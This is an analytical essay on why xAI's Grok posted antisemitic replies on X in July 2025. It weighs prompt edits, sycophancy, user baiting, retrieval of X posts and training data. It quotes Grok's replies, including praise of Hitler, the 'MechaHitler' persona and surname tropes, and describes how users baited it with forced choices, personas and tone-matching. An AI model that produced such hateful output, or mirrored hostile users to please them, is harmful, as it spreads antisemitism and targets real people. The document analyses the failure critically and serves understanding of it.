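The worst replies seem not to have started right after the prompt edit on Sunday evening. Peters and Axios both describe X users noticing them on Tuesday. Stancil's complaint that similar requests had failed two days earlier also fits a change after Sunday, although he may have been thinking of requests made before that evening's edit. Of the evidence from the dates, this best supports xAI's claim about which change caused the replies.

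Field is the exception, having called the episode a "multi-day series of tirades" a week later, which would not fit into xAI's 16 hours. The phrase may include the Hollywood replies, or it may be loose wording. Exact times would settle the matter. A reply praising Hitler from Monday afternoon would seriously undermine xAI's account, as would an obscene Polish post dated before 8 AM on Tuesday in Warsaw, when the update went live there. Deleted posts make this harder to check, but screenshots and archived copies often preserve the time.

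Even if Grok posted few or no offensive replies on Monday, that would not prove it was safe that day. Much of Tuesday's output answered people who had seen the first shocking replies and wanted more. Grok may already have been vulnerable after Sunday's edit, but nobody pushed it hard enough to notice. xAI is also the only source for the update's start and end times.

### The return of the published line

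In mid-July the published line was back in the prompt, and Grok did not repeat the events of 8 July on anything like the same scale. Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, did give its surname as "Hitler" over the following weekend, but xAI attributed that to web searches. If the published line could cause the events of 8 July by itself, its return should have caused something similar.

This is weak evidence, however, because too many other things had changed, including the model. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reported that xAI unveiled Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, and BusinessGhana describes the Grok account on X as running on it the following week. BusinessGhana also attributes earlier antisemitic posts to Grok 4, so it's not a reliable guide to when the bot switched. But if the bot had switched by 15 July, the comparison is between two different models.

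xAI said it had also "refactored the entire system" (reorganised the code around the model) and added new monitoring and pre-release checks. The line therefore went into a different system in mid-July from the one that had received it on 6 July, even if the model was the same.

xAI had also added safeguards to the prompt. The Decoder's report on the apology quotes an instruction to treat subjective viewpoints from both "media and X users" as biased. The 6 July version mentioned only the media, so xAI had restored some of the caution about X that Walls said it had removed. Another new line let the bot ignore a user's restrictions when the user tried to force a partisan answer to a political question. That might have helped on 8 July, when thezvi's account suggests the bot took the name "MechaHitler" after a user offered it a choice between that and "Gigajew". xAI also told the bot not to engage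 directly with people who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it.

xAI reported no test of Sunday's prompt on its own, without the appended block. Its decision to restore the published line is some evidence of what it believed. A company that privately considered that line the cause of the worst week in its product's history would have taken an extraordinary risk by putting it back within days. But Musk had wanted a politically incorrect Grok since at least June, and xAI may have been willing to accept some risk to get one.

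## How much did bait posts and provocative users contribute?

The published prompts were only part of Grok's input on 8 July. Grok was also replying to users who wanted to outrage others or see what they could make it say, and Musk put much of the blame on them. The press documented two cases well enough to check his claim: the thread about "Cindy Steinberg" and the replies in which Grok called itself MechaHitler.

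### The "Cindy Steinberg" thread

The incident began with a bait post, one written to provoke outrage. After floods killed children at a Christian summer camp in Texas, an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the dead "future fascists". The account was probably fake. A comment reproduced by thezvi describes its photos as stolen or AI-generated and its short history as nothing but trolling. Whoever ran it had chosen a recognisably Jewish surname. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), summarising Rolling Stone, says the account drew a torrent of antisemitic abuse, which Grok apparently absorbed.

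Somebody then asked Grok about a picture of a woman. Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* gives the question as "who is this lady?", which is neutral wording. The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* reported that the picture was a screenshot from a TikTok video about female soldiers. NPR traced what seems to be the same video to 2021, four years before the floods, and Israel National News reported that the woman's name tag read "Nielsen". Grok nevertheless identified her as Cindy Steinberg, tagged the X account and added its remark about the surname.

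Grok tagged a real account and repeated its words about the dead children, so it must have found them in text rather than in the picture, either in posts near the request or through a search. CBS News reported that several users noticed the bot apparently drawing on far-right troll accounts. The remark about the surname could also have come from such accounts, because the people abusing the account were the sort who post that meme.

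When users asked what the remark meant, Grok told one that it was a "cheeky nod" to a meme. It told another that noticing the pattern was "empirical observation" and not bigotry, and in a further post it listed Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen as surnames of the same type, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*. Asking Grok to explain itself was hardly manipulation and, if anything, gave it an easy chance to back down.

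The far right then noticed, and Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "incredible things are happening". NPR found that the question about which historical figure could best deal with "this problem" came from a user commenting under Torba's post. Grok named Hitler. NPR and Gizmodo take "this problem" to mean Jews, whereas The Forward takes it to mean hatred of white people, the phrase Grok used in its answer. The question was leading on either reading, but the user didn't mention Hitler. When another user asked what Hitler would do and why it would work, Grok brought up camps on its own.

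Several users also told Grok that it had the wrong woman. CBS News reported that Grok admitted this a number of times but then went back to antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. When a user showed it a screenshot of the Hitler reply, Grok called it "a sarcastic jab at a troll", according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*.

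Grok's relapses are not very surprising, because the model doesn't learn from its own posts and a correction in one thread would not have carried over to another. Even within a thread, Grok may have lost the correction after a few turns if xAI's software passed on only the nearest posts. But outsiders don't know how much of a thread Grok received, so it may also have received the correction and relapsed anyway.

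### Where "MechaHitler" came from

A user brought up the name "MechaHitler" before Grok adopted it, at least in most of the replies. Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces these replies largely to a single post on 8 July, in which an X user joked about Musk coming round from a ketamine trip "to find he made MechaHitler". The post got more than 11,000 likes, and many people called Grok into the replies, where it answered questions about itself.

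In another exchange, a user asked Grok to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". Grok chose the first and described it as "efficient, unyielding and engineered for maximum based output". Anna Salamon, whose comment thezvi quotes, thought it unfair to call this "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". thezvi agreed that the phrase was a stretch, "but only a bit", and thought the trick was a poor one that wouldn't have worked on any other language model. Even if Grok had to choose, it could have picked the other name, and the forced choice doesn't explain why it praised the one it picked.

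Users deliberately provoked Grok, and it readily responded as they wanted. It is unclear whether the MechaHitler joke or the forced choice came first. Either way, the joke only makes sense if Grok had already been praising Hitler, so the day's antisemitic replies led to the name, which then prompted more of them. By the evening, "Mecha-Hitler" was trending on X, and a screenshot of a reply beginning "Yo, MechaHitler here" had spread widely. Any later search for Grok's name would find many such posts.

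The headlines about MechaHitler are therefore weaker evidence against xAI than they seem. They show that Grok would accept a grotesque name from a user, and it would probably have accepted a different one just as readily. The surname remark sounds milder but is more damaging, because the user who received it hadn't asked for anything like it.

### Requested, mirrored and volunteered replies

The replies of 8 July fall roughly into three groups. In requested replies, Grok gave users the offensive content they had asked for. In mirrored replies, it adopted hostility already in the thread. In volunteered replies, it introduced the antisemitism on its own.

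| Kind | What came first | What Grok replied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | A request for a joke about the Holocaust being "old news" | A joke comparing Israel to a clingy ex | Engadget |
| Requested | A request for more "Steinberg-like times it was them" | The names of three Jewish academics who had written about race or multiculturalism | Gizmodo |
| Requested | A choice between two offensive names | "MechaHitler" | thezvi |
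| Mirrored | A leading question under Torba's post | Hitler | NPR |
| Mirrored | Posts from an account called "Aryan Awakening" about "the solution" | Advice to use "red pills" instead, and a reference to Jews as "parasites" | Gizmodo |
| Volunteered | "Who is this lady?" | The remark about the surname | Gizmodo |

Users asked for many of the replies, including the gangster story about Donald Tusk and the violent scenes about Will Stancil. According to Know Your Meme, one thread about Stancil started with users asking Grok to "roast" him and got worse from there. Musk's phrase "too eager to please" describes all of these replies well.

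xAI's account of tone-matching fits the mirrored replies better. Nobody asked Grok to call Jews parasites. It picked up the vocabulary of a neo-Nazi account and used it even while turning down that account's suggestion of mass murder. This is what one would expect from a bot with an instruction to reflect the tone and language of a post.

Neither eagerness to please users nor matching their tone easily explains the antisemitic remarks Grok volunteered. An insult to Jews doesn't please someone who wants only a name, and a four-word question has no hateful tone to match.

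It is harder to say how many antisemitic replies Grok volunteered. The Forward's *How Grok’s Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* describes Grok answering "banal questions" with attacks on people with Jewish surnames, and CNN's *X’s AI chatbot Grok is making antisemitic posts* (2025) mentions antisemitic tropes in "unrelated replies". Neither article includes the questions Grok was answering. Engadget describes Grok bringing up Steinberg "unprompted", but its example is the Hitler reply, which followed a leading question under Torba's post. Engadget also reports an unprompted "88", neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", but this came in the thread where a user had already asked for the Holocaust joke. Both examples look more like Grok mirroring users than volunteering antisemitism.

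The picture of the soldier is therefore the only case in which the press recorded both a neutral question and the antisemitic answer Grok volunteered. Broader descriptions suggest there were probably others. One of the more careful, OHPI's *When AI goes full Nazi*, by an Australian institute that studies online hate, says that Grok produced such material in response to "any related prompt". In May the bot had inserted "white genocide" into answers about baseball, but nothing in the July record is so unrelated to the question. Grok needed some connection to Jews, race or the floods, though apparently only a slight one.

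### Pleasing a user and copying a thread

Musk's explanation and xAI's sound like two versions of the same idea, but they predict different behaviour.

Musk was describing what researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) defines it as language models adapting their answers to please users even when this makes the answers worse or wrong. The paper traces the idea to research from 2022 that attributed sycophancy to a common training method. People judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they approve of, which is not always true or helpful.

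*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user's false claim from flattering the user, and counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. The Hitler question got a rough version of that test on Wednesday morning, when The Forward put it to Grok. Grok named Nelson Mandela, with Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel as other candidates. So Grok could produce a decent answer, but the comparison isn't clean because xAI had intervened overnight and the reporter may have been using the private chat.

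*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a subtler form of sycophancy, in which a model frames its answer from the user's outlook whether or not it agrees with the user. Grok did this in its replies to "Aryan Awakening", where it argued against the user's conclusion but accepted the user's view of Jews.

A bot can tailor its reply to please the person asking, or it can mirror the thread by copying the surrounding text, whoever wrote it. On 8 July it was often impossible to tell which Grok was doing, because the people asking it questions were also filling the threads with abuse. If a critic entered a hateful thread, a bot tailoring its reply to the critic would apologise, while one mirroring the thread would sneer.

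Grok mostly mocked its critics. Gizmodo reports that it answered "pass the mustache" when told it was now "literally Hitler", and offered to put on a hood when a user called it "GroKKK". NPR quotes it telling critics that "truth ain't always comfy". These replies weaken Musk's explanation, since those users plainly wanted Grok to stop. They fit xAI's explanation much better, especially if the bot was matching the tone of its own earlier posts.

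Grok also showed some ordinary sycophancy. It conceded its mistake about the photo when users pressed it, and thezvi notes drily that it opposed genocidal "solutions" if the person asking was Jewish. A bot that both defers to users and matches the tone of a thread could concede a point to one user and then return to that tone, which is roughly what CBS News described.

A larger study of Grok suggests that the mirroring was not limited to 8 July. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving the reply bot between March and early October 2025. They found that it was generally robust against direct abuse, but that users could get round its safety training without a technical attack by giving it a persona or getting it to match their tone. The model then put following the request ahead of its safety rules. Because the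 data include posts from before, during and after the 16 hours in which xAI says the old instructions were live, the study is good evidence of a standing weakness, but not of how much worse it became on 8 July.

*ShareChat* (2025) offers similar evidence from Grok chats outside X's public threads. Software scored the toxicity of users' messages and Grok's answers in 14,380 conversations, and the two rose together, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.465 on two standard measures (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of this is bound to come from people asking for rude material and getting it, and the figures can't separate those cases from ones where Grok mirrored a user's tone unasked. Still, they make it less plausible that Grok matched hostile users only because of three lines in the reply bot's prompt.

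### Is the manipulation story "easily falsified"?

The historian Angus Johnston called the claim that Grok had been manipulated "easily falsified". He said that in one of the most widely shared cases, Grok started the antisemitism with no earlier bigoted posts in the thread, and several users objected without effect. His description fits the thread about the soldier's photo better than any other thread the press described in detail.

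The example counts against Musk's explanation that users manipulated Grok, because asking "who is this lady?" is not an attempt to manipulate it. The failed objections are stronger evidence against his explanation, because a bot that is too eager to please should back down easily when users object.

Johnston's example works less well against xAI's explanation that the bot was susceptible to posts on X. The visible thread may have contained no bigotry, but Grok's answer included an account's name and the content of its post, so it had material from somewhere. If that material included the abuse aimed at the Steinberg account, Grok was still copying bigots from another thread. Johnston could fairly reply that xAI, in its detailed description, referred to earlier posts "in the same X thread". His example does count against that narrower explanation, and to answer it xAI would have to say that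 the bot also copied the tone of posts it had searched for.

Others reached a milder version of Johnston's conclusion. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong", since it is hard to protect a model fully against people who set out to break its rules. But he did not think this fully explained the pro-Nazi replies. Nate Persily said in the Washington Post that tricking a bot into saying terrible things was not very interesting unless it indicated how the bot normally behaved. He added that Grok's normal behavior was hard to know, given Musk's promise of a chatbot that would not shy away from public outrage.

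### What the screenshots leave out

Musk's side still has considerable merit. thezvi, who was scathing about xAI, conceded that the circulating examples were "very obviously" selected and to some extent engineered. Users had unlimited attempts, and screenshots of the successes don't show how many attempts failed. Ten screenshots of a bot praising Hitler could come from ten people trying or from a thousand.

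Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, says people phrased questions to invite Grok to repeat antisemitic claims, partly to test its limits and partly to get posts they could circulate for ideological reasons. The Daily Dot reports that after the Steinberg thread attracted attention, users looked for more odd replies and shared those too, including some from 5 July. NPR compares the episode to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements in less than a day.

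A screenshot may also hide some of what the bot was given. It can crop out earlier posts, and a post can contain text that the bot receives but readers don't see, so a reply that looks spontaneous may have been prompted. Some screenshots may be fake. The Ringer's *Elon Musk’s Grok Has Lost Its Non-Sentient Mind* (2025) remarked that the real ones had become so outlandish that it was hard to tell the difference.

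These are reasons to distrust any single example, including the soldier's photo, and they make it impossible to work out what share of Grok's answers went wrong. They do not account for everything Grok posted that day. Some Reddit users suspected hidden text, but Know Your Meme calls that theory contested because it doesn't explain the scale of Grok's erratic posting. The objection seems right, since Grok used one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the senators' letter, and causing that would have taken a great many concealed messages. xAI also never claimed that the replies were fakes or that hidden messages had caused them.

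Another problem for Musk's side is that people had been baiting Grok for months. Provocation explains why the bad replies were so bad and why they were about Jews, Tusk or Stancil, but not why it suddenly worked so well, as Stancil noticed. The first shocking replies certainly did draw a bigger and nastier crowd, though.

### Did the sources drive the answers?

Some observers thought the problem was what Grok looked up, not its instructions or the people asking. The idea came up over the weekend, when Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" although its published prompts seemed unchanged. One comment quoted by thezvi suggested that retrieval was driving the behaviour and "not the prompts at all".

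That reply does look as if it was based on a single source. Grok credited its criticism of the Democrats to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Asked whether electing more Republicans would be bad, it said no, again citing Heritage, with a brief caveat from the more liberal Brookings Institution. thezvi pointed out that whoever controls the sources then controls the answer, but also that perhaps nobody was controlling them. Grok may just have found a partisan source that day and might have found a neutral or left-leaning one on another. thezvi objected most to the bot speaking so confidently because it had found one source.

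The journalist Charlie Warzel gave a similar explanation for Tuesday's replies on Iowa Public Radio's *What happened when Grok praised Hitler* (2025). He said xAI wanted Grok to be less politically correct and to draw its answers from posts across X, and that Grok began replying like a neo-Nazi after using X for "some reference points." Warzel mainly blamed the quality of conversation on X, where Musk had reinstated many white nationalists.

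Retrieval of posts from X is the most promising explanation for the unprompted antisemitic replies. It would account for the false identification, which required a name that wasn't in the image, and for hateful answers to neutral questions in threads with no hateful users. It also fits the limited range of topics that drew such replies, since a search about the Steinberg account would return abuse, while one about baseball would return ordinary posts about the sport. Retrieval would also tend to make the problem worse, because searches could soon find Grok's own posts and the arguments about them.

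This explanation has two weaknesses. First, nobody outside xAI has seen what Grok retrieved for any of these replies, so the explanation is inferred from the replies themselves. Second, X had long been full of antisemitic posts, and a bot can find such a post without adopting its opinions, so something else must have made Grok imitate them. Sunday's removal of the cautions about X posts, if Wyatt Walls described it correctly, would have made this more likely. So would an instruction to reflect the tone of a post, if Grok also applied it to search results.

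xAI itself took the problem seriously within days, at least for Grok 4. After the new model had picked up "Hitler" as a surname from the web, the company told it that outside sources about its own identity "cannot be trusted", in an instruction that Willison quotes. That would have been useful advice for a bot answering questions under a post about MechaHitler. It would not have helped with the photo of the soldier, because the instruction covers only what other people write about Grok.

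## Can a few lines in a prompt change a chatbot this much?

X had been full of antisemitic posts for years before Grok began imitating them so freely. xAI attributes the change to three sentences in a prompt. That seems a small cause for such a large effect, and several people who know language models well doubted that a prompt edit could have produced it.

### How an instruction changes the speaker

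An instruction is part of the text from which a model predicts each next word. It makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, much as the first page of a book narrows down what could be on the second. It doesn't switch a rule on or off, as a setting in ordinary software would.

An instruction can change the kind of speaker the model imitates. A model learns to predict text written by millions of people, so it has to pick up how encyclopaedia editors, football fans and neo-Nazis on forums write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the first stage of training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant, but leaves the others available.

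The three authors are unsure how complete this picture is, but they cite research that found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Training can strengthen these patterns, and so can a system prompt or examples of the trait in the text the model receives, such as a thread full of sneering posts.

Some prompts state directly what character a chatbot should play. According to 404 Media, xAI's prompt for one Grok companion includes the sentence "You are a crazy conspiracist" and says the character spends a lot of time on 4chan. The instructions added in July were less direct. They told the bot to match the tone of each post, so its character depended largely on the thread it was replying to. Under a post about football, it would probably have sounded like a football fan.

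Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much different kinds of system prompt change a model's internal activity. They tested 20 prompts on 17 open models, not including Grok, by asking each model the same 100 ordinary questions with and without each prompt. Prompts that assigned a character, such as a grumpy old man or a Shakespearean actor, noticeably changed about 50% of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Safety instructions changed about 7%, hardly more than a minimal prompt did. Models whose layers changed more also tended to change their answers more.

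A prompt that lifted restrictions ("you have no restrictions") had as shallow an effect as the safety instructions. This may help distinguish the published line, which was a permission, from the operative lines, which read more like a description of a person. If Grok resembled the models in the study, the description would have changed it more than the permission did. However, the study did not measure hateful output or behaviour in hostile threads.

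### Three lines in a hostile thread

The operative lines told the bot to match the tone of a post, to be engaging like a human, and not to fear giving offence. Each line is slight evidence that the speaker is not a careful assistant, because careful assistants keep an even tone when others don't, add disclaimers that few people on X would write, and try not to offend.

Clues like these can multiply each other's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are a million to one that the model will reply to a hostile thread as a careful assistant rather than as another sneering poster. Suppose also that each of the three lines multiplies the odds of a sneering reply by 100. One line alone raises the chance of a sneering reply to about 1 in 10,000, which nobody would notice. Two lines raise it to about 1 in 100, and all three raise it to 1 in 2.

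Real instructions act less independently than in this example. The effect of the tone line depends on the thread, and in a polite thread it would favour the assistant. But the example shows how three fairly harmless sentences could combine to produce an effect that none of them could produce alone.

The bot's own words then add to the evidence about who is speaking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, wrote on 9 July that a model producing a certain kind of statement tries to predict what a producer of such statements would write next, "and that gets super ugly". This loop operates within a single reply as well as across a thread, because every word the model writes becomes input for the next.

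Models drift out of character in long exchanges. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises several experiments on this. In one, LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, talked to itself and moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds. In another, several models talked to each other, and instructions that encouraged debate made their characters less stable.

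*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the bot's own earlier replies may have mattered less than the next user's post. Researchers measured how close each model stayed to its assistant character across 15,000 user messages. This depended most on the latest message and less on how close the model had been before. On X, though, the latest message was often a reaction to the bot's last reply, and on 8 July it was frequently a request for more of the same. The bot's earlier replies could therefore have influenced later ones through users' reactions as well as through the text itself. The messages that pushed models furthest out of character included requests for creative writing in a particular voice, such as the one from the user who wanted a gangster story about Donald Tusk.

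### What removing a line proves

xAI found its three lines by ablation, which is a sensible way to find out what to delete. The method is less reliable for explaining why something happened, because an effect usually needs several conditions and removing any one of them can end it.

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) masked words in a prompt, had a model continue the text 100 times, and counted how many continuations a classifier marked as toxic. They needed many runs because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single non-toxic reply after masking proves very little.

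One of their prompts was an unfinished sentence about Breitbart, a right-wing news site, publishing a call to fly the Confederate flag when Steve Bannon ran the site. Given the whole prompt, the open model LLaMA wrote something toxic in 9 of 100 runs. Masking "Bannon" reduced this to 0, but so did masking "Under", the first word. The toxic text depended on "Under" being in that prompt, but that doesn't make the word its cause in the ordinary sense.

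The model also matters. Another of their prompts, a fragment about a "band of merry Trump-", produced toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with LLaMA and in 3 of 100 with OLMo, a different open model.

The table applies the same reasoning to the operative lines, using invented numbers. Model A is the model from the odds example above, and Model B's training has made it a thousand times less likely to take on the sneering character. Each figure is the number of hateful replies in 1,000 runs of the same hostile thread.

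| Instructions in the prompt (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole appended block | 500 | 1 |
| Block without the media line | 500 | 1 |
| Block without the tone line | 10 | 0 |
| Block without the engagement line | 10 | 0 |
| Block without the offence line | 10 | 0 |
| Block without all three operative lines | 0 | 0 |

An engineer testing Model A would correctly report that the media line made no difference, that each of the other three lines did, and that removing all three solved the problem. An engineer testing Model B would hardly notice any effect from the lines. The instructions are identical in both columns, so the difference between 500 and 1 comes entirely from the models.

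xAI's experiments could therefore have been accurate in every detail without showing that the prompt was the whole cause. If nothing else changed on Monday night, they explain why the replies got so much worse on Tuesday. They don't explain why three sentences that many companies might give to a chatty social media bot had such an effect on this one. The hostile threads would pass the same test as the operative lines, since without them many of the replies would presumably have stopped too.

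Models differ widely in how strongly a prompt affects them. Usama and Chang found that character prompts changed 81.5% of the layers in one large LLaMA model but only 33% in a Qwen model of about the same size. Grok seems to have been one of the more susceptible models, if Migliarini and colleagues are right that users could bypass its safety training just by giving it a persona.

An ablation is more convincing when its result also predicts new cases. Goethals and colleagues identified words in news headlines that made OLMo write right-leaning stories, then tested headlines they had not analysed before. Headlines rich in those words led to right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for headlines chosen at random. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. xAI reported only on threads that had already gone wrong. It could have run a similar test by adding the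 three lines to the prompt in hostile threads that the bot had previously handled well.

### The New York Times tests

The best outside evidence that prompt edits could change Grok's answers comes from tests that the New York Times published in September 2025. According to The Decoder, the reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. Before each round, they recreated an older version of the bot by loading a system prompt that xAI had used in the past.

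One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which contained the published line, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Its answer on the number of genders also changed, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to only two on 11 July.

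By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. According to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's summary that Grok "still leaned left" on these topics makes it sound as though those answers had not moved.

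heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* adds that the first update after the Hitler posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and that this lasted only a few days. The update was presumably the deletion of the published line on Tuesday evening. If so, the Times had carried out a small ablation of its own, and the line did affect Grok's politics.

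The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests the public bot's political slant came mostly from its prompt, and counts against the idea that xAI had trained a model that would give far-right answers even without instructions.

But the tests are much weaker evidence about praise of Hitler. Mainstream politicians give a range of answers to questions about taxes or abortion, and an edit can move a model along that range without taking it near Nazism. The survey questions also weren't part of a hostile thread, the condition that mattered most in xAI's account. The prompts in The Decoder's summary follow the published history, which never included the appended instructions, so the Times probably didn't test the lines at issue.

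A later experiment shows how much a chatbot's answers can depend on the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, varying only the political views that the user revealed. Grok 4.3, a much later model than the one that posted the antisemitic replies in July 2025, refused to take a position on abortion in 85% of its answers. When it did take one, its answers averaged 4.05 for strongly liberal users and 0.07 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

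Timoneda also included a user who sympathised with the Nazi period, and the systems mostly still condemned Nazism. A model can therefore change its answers a lot on a contested issue but hardly at all on a settled one. Sunday's edit moved Grok to the right on government spending, but we can't infer from that whether it also weakened the model's resistance to praising Hitler.

The result of Timoneda's harmless control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, may be more relevant to July. All six systems adapted to the user's taste, and Grok did so most strongly. This is some support for the view that Grok is unusually ready to go along with people, but it comes from a later model answering a trivial question, so it is limited evidence about Grok's behavior in 2025.

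### The doubters

The people who doubted the prompt explanation mostly did so before xAI had named the lines it blamed. On 9 July, thezvi wrote that the published line would not have made rival models behave this way, but that judgment did not cover the instruction to match a thread's tone, which xAI disclosed later. thezvi's "baseline presumption" was that xAI had also fine-tuned the model.

That judgement about rival models is compatible with what xAI said later. If ChatGPT would have ignored the line, it is like Model B in the table, and Grok could still be like Model A. thezvi also mentioned that, by all reports at the time, the private Grok chat had behaved normally while the public bot had not, and commented that "context and configurations matter". This favours xAI's explanation. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from their inputs, either the instructions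 or the posts.

Solomon Messing, the former Twitter researcher, was also judging the published line. He told Engadget that a change in training would "more likely explain this than a system prompt", especially a prompt that didn't explicitly forbid Nazi statements. He said a developer who wanted to prevent hateful replies would do it in training or with a separate filter, and he compared relying on a single prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. This is a good argument about how xAI should have built the bot, but a weaker one about what caused the replies, because xAI may have built it badly.

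Roon, an OpenAI researcher who posts under that name, wrote that it is very hard to make a chatbot even centrist after the usual training on human ratings, let alone "right reactionary", and that xAI "must have beat this guy up pretty hard". Taken alone, this remark suggests heavy retraining.

But the journalist Joe Weisenthal then asked why a company couldn't add a hidden prompt telling the model how to answer. Roon replied that it could, but that the model would turn into "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", and supposed that this was what Grok was doing. So Roon thought a prompt could produce a right-wing Grok, but an incoherent one. That description fits a bot that admitted it had identified the wrong woman and then went back to insulting her, and that turned down a call for mass murder while referring to Jews as parasites. It also fits the Times tests, in which Grok's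 economic answers moved right and its social answers moved left.

Roon's reply does create one problem for xAI, because Roon listed "taboos," along with writing style and overall worldview, among the ingrained habits that are hard to remove with a prompt. The taboo against praising Hitler should be among the strongest in a commercial chatbot. If three lines were enough to overcome it, either Grok's training had never made it very strong or something else had already weakened it.

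### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody outside xAI seems to have published a test of the appended instructions on a Grok model. xAI published the instructions in full on 12 July 2025, and the Times showed that outsiders could load old prompts through the API, so someone could have run at least a rough test.

Independent researchers did produce replies similar to those in Grok's previous failure, the "white genocide" posts of May, by putting extra text in front of ordinary questions, according to *Grok's MechaHitler Antisemitic Rant shows how Generative AI can be Weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025). That is direct evidence that a short addition to a prompt can make Grok bring up an extremist theme in answers about baseball. But the researchers told the model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite a particular chant. The July instructions supplied only an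 attitude, not the content, so the May result doesn't necessarily apply to them. Foulds and colleagues also noted this difference, but they compared May with only the published July lines because they wrote before xAI revealed the others.

Laboratory work on toxic output doesn't quite test prompts like xAI's. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), for example, compares a neutral system prompt with one that explicitly calls for toxic, violent text and one that forbids it. xAI's lines fall between these cases, because they don't call for hateful text and become dangerous only when combined with a hateful thread.

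Repeating the incident exactly would require the original threads, many of which xAI has deleted, the software that gathered the bot's input, and the same version of Grok 3. A partial test would still be useful. Researchers could run the block and the normal prompt on Grok 3 in similar hostile threads, then on a few rival models. If the block made all of them hateful, the instructions would be mostly to blame. If only Grok became hateful, the block might still have triggered the replies, but the more important question would be why Grok was so susceptible.

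## Had the underlying model been changed as well?

Grok may have been susceptible because of how xAI had trained it. xAI denies that the model was at fault, and its lawyer, Lily Lim, told Congress that nobody had altered it. Outsiders have still suggested several ways the model could have been responsible. Some require a change that xAI denies making, while others require only an existing weakness.

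### Hateful training data

A model learns the phrases and habits of antisemites in the first stage of training, from the same text that teaches it everything else. Solomon Messing, a former Twitter researcher, told Engadget that a model exposed to such content may "mimic the style and substance of the worst offenders on the internet". Grok has probably had more exposure than most models. The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025) notes that Grok has access to all of X's data, which other chatbots lack.

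Engadget's reporter wondered whether X's move to the right under Musk had corrupted this training data. Messing thought it possible. He said that if a platform removes moderation, its users may increasingly be people who tolerate hateful speech, and the data then "drifts in a more hateful direction". But he said nobody could be sure without knowing what was in the data.

In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, the writer Byrne Hobart argued that people who don't care about an author's surname rarely post about it, so text that remarks on surnames comes disproportionately from people with a grudge. A model that learns from this text may give their opinions too much weight. This fits "every damn time" very well, but the same imbalance must exist in the data of every large chatbot, and the others weren't posting the meme. Roon, the OpenAI researcher, replied that the assistant character in these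 models is associated with encyclopaedias and news articles, which would normally keep it away from that kind of text.

Training data may explain why Grok could write like a neo-Nazi at all, but it can't explain why Grok started doing so that week. As Engadget points out, gradual drift wouldn't make Grok so antisemitic after a single update. Hateful posts may accumulate on X for years, but they can change the model itself only when xAI trains a new version.

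### Musk's request for "divisive facts"

Fine-tuning works much faster, and on 21 June 2025 Musk had invited X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies weren't true. Czopek found claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios reported that other replies denied the Holocaust.

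The request was part of a bigger plan. The Decoder reported that Musk wanted Grok 3.5, which he considered renaming Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the corrected version.

If xAI had fine-tuned the bot on the replies, that would easily explain the July posts, because a model trained on Holocaust denial learns to write it. thezvi described a less direct route. Many people on X imply an ugly conclusion without stating it, because they know they shouldn't. If a company trains a model to treat what these people say as true and to spell out everything that follows, the model will state the conclusion.

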